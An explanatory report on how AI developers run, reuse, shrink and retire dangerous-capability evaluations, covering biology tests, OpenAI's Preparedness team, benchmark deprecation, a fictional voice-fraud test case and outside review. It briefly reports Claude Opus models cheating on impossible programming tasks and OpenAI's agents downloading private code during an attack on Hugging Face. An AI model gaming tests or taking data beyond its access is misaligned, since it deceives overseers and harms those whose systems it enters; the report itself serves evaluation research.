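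The test results were mixed. On 350 unpublished virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40%. When it had to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, it beat earlier models but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who spent several hours with the agent thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but it made mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

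AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI replied, in effect, that o3 and its other recent models had already been close to the threshold. Several small improvements can push a model over the threshold even if no single one looks important. This is a good reason to keep a record of results over time, but a developer could also use it to justify safeguards on every later model. OpenAI treated its next major model, GPT-5, the same way and gave the same reason (OpenAI). *Risky Business*, a report by the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends the precautionary classification as an example for other developers.

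Nobody has shown that these safeguards prevented an attack. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that the threat was absent, because novices using mid-2025 models without classifiers got no clear benefit. But the result was imprecise, and novices are only some of the people Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about. To support the claim that the safeguards prevented an attack, a developer would need records of blocked requests from people who could have carried out a plan, and some reason to think they didn't get the same help elsewhere. The safeguards' drawbacks are easier to see. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

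### What testers can use again

If the biological threat receded, testers could still use some of what they had built. Test environments are easy to reuse because the software that gives a model a computer, some tools and a task depends little on what the task is. Before testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a newer, much harder set chosen to run on its existing software. Models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower, so OpenAI ran two older models on the new set for a fair comparison.

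Grading methods can be reused for other threats with some work. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote detailed marking schemes for long questions about biological threats. OpenAI had a model mark the answers, compared its marks with a biosecurity expert's, and adjusted both the scheme and the grader. A team working on chemical weapons could follow the same steps but would need its own marking scheme and a chemist to check the marks. Methods of writing questions can be reused too. SecureBio used the method it had developed for virology to write one test on dangerous human pathogens and another on molecular biology.

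Expert networks are useful mainly within a field, since a virologist can't judge an attack on a power station. Within biology, they have already served several purposes. SecureBio advised Anthropic on its threat models, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, and later helped examine why the novices in the laboratory trial got so little from AI. Its staff have spent years learning to question models as well as handle viruses, and a developer would struggle to replace them quickly.

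Agreements on access depend even less on the threat. They let outsiders use a model before release, often in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A problem in one evaluation can lead to better terms for all the others. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. It stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought, and on some questions it then scored lower than o3. An agreement to keep the version fixed during testing would have prevented this, and would help a team testing for hacking just as much.

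Fixed sets of questions lose their value much faster. Models become too capable for them, as they did with the virology questions, or find the answers. OpenAI first reported that o3 with web access scored 43% on the faulty laboratory procedures, but lowered the figure after removing more contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers or can look them up.

Thresholds don't carry over either, because each was set for one threat model. Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerned people with basic scientific training. It can't be used to judge how much help would be too much for a government laboratory, let alone how much hacking ability is dangerous. Human baselines have the same limit. The scientists' 42% is a useful comparison only for those 108 questions about procedures.

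### How much reuse can justify

Almost any large project leaves something useful behind, so its defenders can nearly always find a benefit afterwards. Anthropic, for example, limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Anthropic says this forced it to learn how data flows out of those systems and made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions. The benefit may well be real, but this is Anthropic's own assessment, and it gives no measurement. A later use is more convincing if somebody named it in advance, as the FDA did with mpox, or if an outsider can compare a team that had the earlier work with one that didn't.

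A real benefit may still be too small to justify the cost. Say a developer spends $10 million on biology tests, and its hacking team later reuses software from them that would have cost $2 million to build. Adapting it costs $500,000, so the reuse saves $1.5 million. Unless the biological threat justified the remaining $8.5 million, the developer should have spent that money on something else. A developer that only wanted the software could have built it directly for $2 million. Likewise, Wall Street could have rehearsed for a disaster for far less than $5 billion.

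This limit doesn't hold when the next threat leaves no time to build a replacement. In July 2022, no amount of money could have produced a newly developed and tested mpox vaccine by August. Similarly, AI testers who get a few days with a model don't have time to recruit virologists or negotiate access. The case for keeping capacity is therefore strongest for the parts that take longest to build, such as relationships with experts, and weaker for software that a competent programmer could rewrite in a week.

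Dangerous test material can leak if it is kept. Some of the questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. A leaked copy with the answers would give an attacker the practical knowledge that the questions were meant to measure. Anthropic keeps the details of its biological threat models secret so as not to encourage attempts. Keeping versions of a model that never refuse is also dangerous, because even private storage can fail. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents downloaded private collections of code.

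Secrecy reduces this danger but makes reuse harder, since another developer can't learn much from a test it can't see. Developers can partly avoid this conflict by keeping the questions secret but sharing how they wrote and graded them, and these methods also stay useful longer than the questions do.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Test software and marking schemes are little use without people who know how they work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people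 responsible for biology and for hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public.

OpenAI denied the main claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, adding that its research leaders for the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework* all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The publication admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report.

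The two accounts are closer than they sound. OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense, and outsiders can't settle that from a statement and an unnamed source's description.

If the staff stayed, most of their skill stayed too, and the biology testers may even work better alongside the people who build biology safeguards. The fields are more likely to lose the work they share, such as maintaining test software, keeping results comparable from year to year, and noticing when hacking needs the experts' time more than biology does. People can also leave. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* mentions a wave of executive departures in the same period.

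Outsiders could judge the change better from OpenAI's later evaluations than from its organisation chart. If the company takes longer to test a model of similar complexity, or stops running older models for comparison, it has probably lost some capacity. Threats outside the three categories are harder for the arrangement to handle. None of the research leaders OpenAI mentioned is obviously responsible for persuasion, so if it became urgent again, Jain would presumably have to find someone to take it on.

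## How should testers decide whether to keep, shrink or retire an evaluation?

Staff, tools and expert contacts are expensive to maintain, so testers eventually have to choose which old evaluations to keep running. Most published advice on retiring a test is about faulty tests. The decision is harder when the threat has receded, because the test may still work even though there is less reason to run it.

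### Retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark:

- Saturation: models score too near the maximum.
- Contamination: models have memorised the answers.
- Statistical bias: a model can score well by exploiting an imbalance, for example by calling every sample harmless when most of them are.
- Annotation errors: too many of the reference answers are wrong. Researchers who checked the virology questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, found errors in 57% of them.
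- Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it.
- Invalidated assumptions: a simplification built into the benchmark no longer holds.
- Semantic drift: the task or its labels have changed their meaning.

San Joaquin and colleagues want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents building up over time, and they give no numerical thresholds, such as the share of wrong answers at which a benchmark must be retired. They distinguish partial from full deprecation. If some answers are wrong or have leaked, the owners can correct or remove those items and keep the rest. If the task has become irrelevant or a basic assumption has failed, the whole benchmark usually has to be retired.

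The process has three phases. During assessment, the benchmark's owners or an outside body check it against the criteria, and anyone who disagrees can appeal. The reporting phase produces a document with the reasons for the decision, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to read past scores. Notification then puts a warning wherever people find the benchmark, much as journals mark retracted articles. A sample report covers the programming benchmark SWE-bench and is fictional except for the flaws it describes. Reviewers had rejected 68.3% of the benchmark's tasks as unclear or unfairly graded, so the report tells users to stop comparing models by their old scores and to switch to a corrected version within six months.

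This framework needs some additions before testers can use it for a receded threat. San Joaquin and colleagues define deprecation as no longer using a benchmark on current and future models. That suits a benchmark with wrong answers, which will stay wrong unless someone corrects them. But a threat can come back, so testers also need to agree on what would make them resume testing. They need evidence that the threat itself has receded, because evidence that the test is bad doesn't show this. When models saturate a test of a dangerous skill, testers need a harder one.

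### How developers already scale their testing

Developers have rules for testing less when they expect to learn little from it. OpenAI runs automated tests, followed by deeper studies where needed, on "covered" models. It covers every new frontier model it plans to release, and covers an existing model again if it changes how people can use it, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further.

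OpenAI treats derived models more lightly. If it compresses or fine-tunes a model that was below the High level, or trains a smaller one to imitate it, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable. This is sensible for compressed models, which are rarely better than the original, but riskier for fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning can add skills. OpenAI's rules do cover an update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, but testers need to run at least a small test to notice one.

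Anthropic ran automated safety tests on Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4, although its rules at the time didn't require them. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. That meant at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods), or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic skipped most of the automated tests that had saturated, and left out human trials, expert probing and new tests by government partners. The scores barely changed, with Opus 4.1 solving 18 of 35 hacking challenges compared with 16 for Opus 4.

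The small programme also revealed a mistake. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible programming tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, so anyone comparing it with the published figure would have thought that cheating had more than tripled, when it had hardly changed.

Another useful feature of Anthropic's rule is that it measures change from the last fully assessed model. If a developer doubled effective compute with each update, the rule would require a new full assessment at the second update, when compute reached four times that model's level. A rule that compared each model only with its predecessor would never require one, because compute would only double each time.

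The European Union has a similar provision in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Developers must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They judge similarity by benchmark scores and by features such as the model's architecture. A "similarly safe or safer" model may also be exempt from the duty to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

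Comparing a new model with an older one in this way can save a lot of duplicated work, but it shows only that the new model is no more dangerous than the older one. If attackers have changed their methods since the older model was assessed, the result carried over to the new model is out of date.

Anthropic has since moved away from letting pre-set tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains why in announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Slower studies haven't resolved the question either, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

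Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still names dangerous levels of capability, but it calls for a strong overall argument about risk instead of a particular score. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must discuss what has changed. In May, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) used the opposite comparison, arguing that risk is low partly because the model doesn't go beyond the more capable Mythos Preview.

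This flexibility makes it easier to drop a test that is no longer informative, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a useful one is dropped, because they have no fixed list of tests to compare with. A developer that argues from the whole body of evidence should therefore say which part of its argument a retired test supported and what supports that part now.

### A procedure and a worked case

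None of these rules covers the whole decision about a receded threat. The procedure below combines them with the earlier arguments about evidence and cost, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

1. Name the decision that the test serves.
2. State why the threat seems to have receded, and what would show that it hasn't.
3. Run a positive control.
4. Choose full testing, a sentinel test or an archive.
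5. Set an expiry date and reopening triggers.
6. Publish the reason, and explain how to read the old results.

Tern, a fictional developer, makes models that can talk on the phone. It worries that fraudsters will use them to get into other people's bank accounts. In its test, the model phones actors who play call-centre staff and tries to make them reset a customer's password. A full run takes 200 calls, three weeks and $400,000. Two years ago, a model called Tern 3 succeeded in 35% of calls. Since then, most banks have started requiring customers to confirm phone resets in the bank's app. When the actors follow the new rules, the latest model, Tern 5, never succeeds. The product team wants to drop the test.

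Tern uses the result to decide whether customers must prove their identity before using the voice feature. The checks cost Tern about $2 million in sales per release. If the law required the checks, no result could change the decision, and Tern could archive the test at once.

The product team's draft reason is that Tern's models "no longer pose a fraud risk". The testers object that the banks changed, not the models. They write instead that 46 of the 50 largest banks in Tern's markets no longer allow resets by phone alone. This version makes it clear that the banks' rules are what to watch. It also exposes a weakness in the argument, because fraudsters can concentrate on the other four banks. Even if those banks have only 3% of the customers, they may account for a much larger share of the remaining danger. The testers add that they would change their minds if banks brought back phone resets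 or fraudsters found a way around the app.

For the positive control, the testers run Tern 3 again under the banks' old rules, expecting it to succeed in about a third of calls, but it succeeds in only 3 of 40. The actors have taken hundreds of these calls and hang up on anything that sounds synthetic, which real bank staff probably don't do. With new actors, Tern 3 succeeds in 13 of 40, so the test works again. Tern 5 then succeeds in 24 of 40 calls under the old rules and in none of 40 under the new ones. The new rules seem to stop it, although 40 failures can't exclude a success rate of up to about 7%. Because Tern 5 is much more skilled than Tern 3, the threat will come back larger than it was if the banks relax their rules.

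Tern now has three options. It can keep the full test. It can run a sentinel test of 20 calls for $20,000 at each release, and normally run the full test after an alarm. Or it can archive the test, storing the software, scripts and marking guide but running nothing. The testers estimate that the threat, if real, would lead to $40 million of fraud, all of which the identity checks would prevent. They think that the full test catches 90% of dangerous models and the sentinel test 60%, and that each raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. If the two tests' errors are independent, the likelihood of the threat determines which option is cheapest once expected fraud is included.

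| Probability that the threat is real | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2% | Archive |
| About 0.2% to 3.3% | Sentinel test |
| About 3.3% to 26% | Full test |
| Above about 26% | Identity checks without a test |

Before the banks changed their rules, the testers put the probability at 10%, so the full test was the right choice. They now put it at 2%. At that probability, the expected cost is about $440,000 with the sentinel test, $610,000 with the full test and $800,000 with the archive. The 2% estimate is rough, but the sentinel test remains the best choice unless the true probability is far below 2% or above about 3%.

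An archived test would also be slow to restart, which these figures don't include. Tern would need six weeks to hire and train new actors, but its testers usually get a model only four weeks before release, so the test would be ready too late. A software-only test could restart sooner, if somebody checks now and then that it still runs.

Tern chooses the sentinel test. The actors follow the weakest rules still in use at any of the 50 banks, because fraudsters would target that bank. Tern changes the actors every time and includes a few calls by Tern 3 under the old rules as a control.

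The decision to shrink the test expires after 12 months, and the full test resumes unless someone renews the decision with fresh evidence about the banks. Without this default, a busy team could make a temporary reduction permanent by doing nothing. The right period depends on how soon the reason for shrinking the test could stop being true. But a very short period can lead teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, which is why Anthropic lengthened its required interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024.

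Tern also fixes its reopening triggers in advance and makes one person responsible for checking each of them every month.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The model gets into an account in any sentinel call | Full test before release |
| Two or more of the 50 banks bring back phone resets | Identity checks for new customers at once, full test within 15 working days |
| A bank or the police report fraud with a synthetic voice | Investigation within 5 working days |
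| Tern plans to publish the model's weights or let customers fine-tune it | Full test before the change |

The sentinel test can detect a change in the model, but it can't detect a change in the banks' rules until somebody updates the actors' instructions. Tern therefore needs triggers based on outside events as well as scores. The trigger for fine-tuning follows OpenAI's rule about changes in how people can use a model. Each trigger also needs a response attached, because otherwise people will argue about what to do while the threat is growing. A developer may have to act quickly. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests of its model Astra, along with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

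Finally, Tern publishes a short notice. It gives the reason for shrinking the test, the expiry date and the triggers, but not the scripts, which would help fraudsters. It also explains the old results. Tern 3 scored 35% under rules that most banks have since abandoned. Tern 5's zero reflects the banks' new rules and doesn't show that the model is bad at deceiving people. The zeros from before the change of actors are too unreliable to compare with later scores. Without this explanation, a journalist or regulator could reasonably read the fall from 35% to zero as evidence of a safer model.

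Four months later, the police report a fraud that used a synthetic voice. Tern investigates and finds that the caller was a human impostor. The investigation takes two people a day each.

Five months later, two large banks start allowing phone resets again because customers who had lost their phones couldn't get into their accounts. The sentinel test had been clean at the last release because the actors were following the rules then in force. Tern's monthly check finds the change three weeks after it happened, and Tern requires identity checks for new customers the same day. Because it has kept the software running and has actors on call, it finishes the full test in 12 working days. Under the banks' new rules, the current model gets into the account in 31 of 200 calls. Tern keeps the identity checks, extends them to existing customers, returns to full testing and warns the banks.

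The procedure left customers of those banks exposed for three weeks, and a weekly check would have shortened that period. But if Tern had dropped the test when the product team asked, it would have had neither the monthly check nor a test ready to run. The threat returned without any change to the model, so even careful comparison of each new model with the last would have missed it.

### Who should decide

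The product team had an interest in dropping Tern's test, and real developers have similar interests. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to retire benchmarks on which their models look good. They were writing mainly about benchmarks where a high score is flattering. In a safety test, passing makes a model look good, so a company may be tempted to keep an easy test that every model passes and drop an expensive one that its model might fail. People who build tests may want to keep them to protect their own work and reputation.

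A developer's choice of threshold can matter as much as its choice of tests. Anthropic relaxed its warning threshold in the virus-protocol trial from 4.5 critical errors to 1.8, which made no difference to the result for Opus 4.6. But its next major model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, which would have triggered the old warning but not the new one, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the part of the model's system card on catastrophic risks. The revision may well have been right. Anthropic had consulted experts and published the new threshold about two months earlier, nobody in the later trial produced a complete protocol, and the company also relied on more than a dozen expert testers. Still, outsiders had no part in approving the change, which Anthropic made shortly before one of its own models reached the old threshold.

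OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision with their own leaders. At OpenAI, the internal safety group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. Outside review of these reports is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the first condition as a very high bar. Anthropic itself judges whether a report meets either condition.

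Anthropic has since given some of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company alongside its board. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the trust demand an outside review and requires it to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but the trust still has to know that something is worth reviewing. Notifying it whenever a test is retired would help.

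Publishing the rules also allows people without formal power to check whether a company follows them. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic missed its deadline for explaining how Mythos Preview changed its assessment of risk. The dispute is partly about when the company deployed the model publicly. Whoever is right, an outsider could raise the objection only because Anthropic had published what should trigger the discussion. Critics could not check a trigger that depends on a private judgement, such as "if we become concerned".

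San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting a government agency, an industry body or a public-interest group retire a benchmark even if its owners disagree or have abandoned it. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their documents when the list changes. To guard against mistakes, they want independent experts to review the outside body's decisions and benchmark owners to be able to appeal. In one of their examples, a safety institute retires a flawed test of chemical-weapons skills. The owners appeal, the institute tells them what to add, and they produce a better version.

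The usual reply is that outside bodies lack the access and staff to do this well, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its Risk Reports. METR and Epoch AI had so little time with Mythos Preview that *Section 2* describes their results as a lower bound on what it can do. The EU's exemption for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator also implies that there may not be enough evaluators. An outside body may also have poor incentives. If the public blames it for every missed danger and somebody else pays for the tests, it will be reluctant to retire any of them.

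But deciding whether to retire a test requires much less access than running it. A reviewer of Tern's decision would need the stated reason, the positive control results, the cost estimates and the list of triggers. Two competent people could read those in a few days without access to the model, and they could phone the banks to check the claim about them. They would probably ask why the same actors had been taking the calls for two years. They couldn't verify that Tern reported its scores honestly without seeing the records or repeating part of the test.

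In a workable arrangement, the developer would propose shrinking or retiring a test and an outside reviewer would decide whether to approve it, but the developer's own testers could reopen the test without approval. Closing a test would be harder than reopening it, which makes sense where a missed threat would do far more harm than an unnecessary test. If no reviewer is available, the developer could still go ahead, but the decision would expire after, say, three months instead of 12. This would give the developer a reason to help find and pay for reviewers. The EU's exemption creates the opposite incentive, because a shortage of evaluators leaves the developer with less to do.

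This arrangement could fill the calendar with old tests that nobody is willing to close. To prevent that, a decision to keep a full test should expire too. Every year, the test's owners would have to show which decision it could still change and what resources it uses, and the reviewer could recommend closing it. Where testers have only a few days with each model, the reviewer should also ask which newer test they are leaving out to run the old one.
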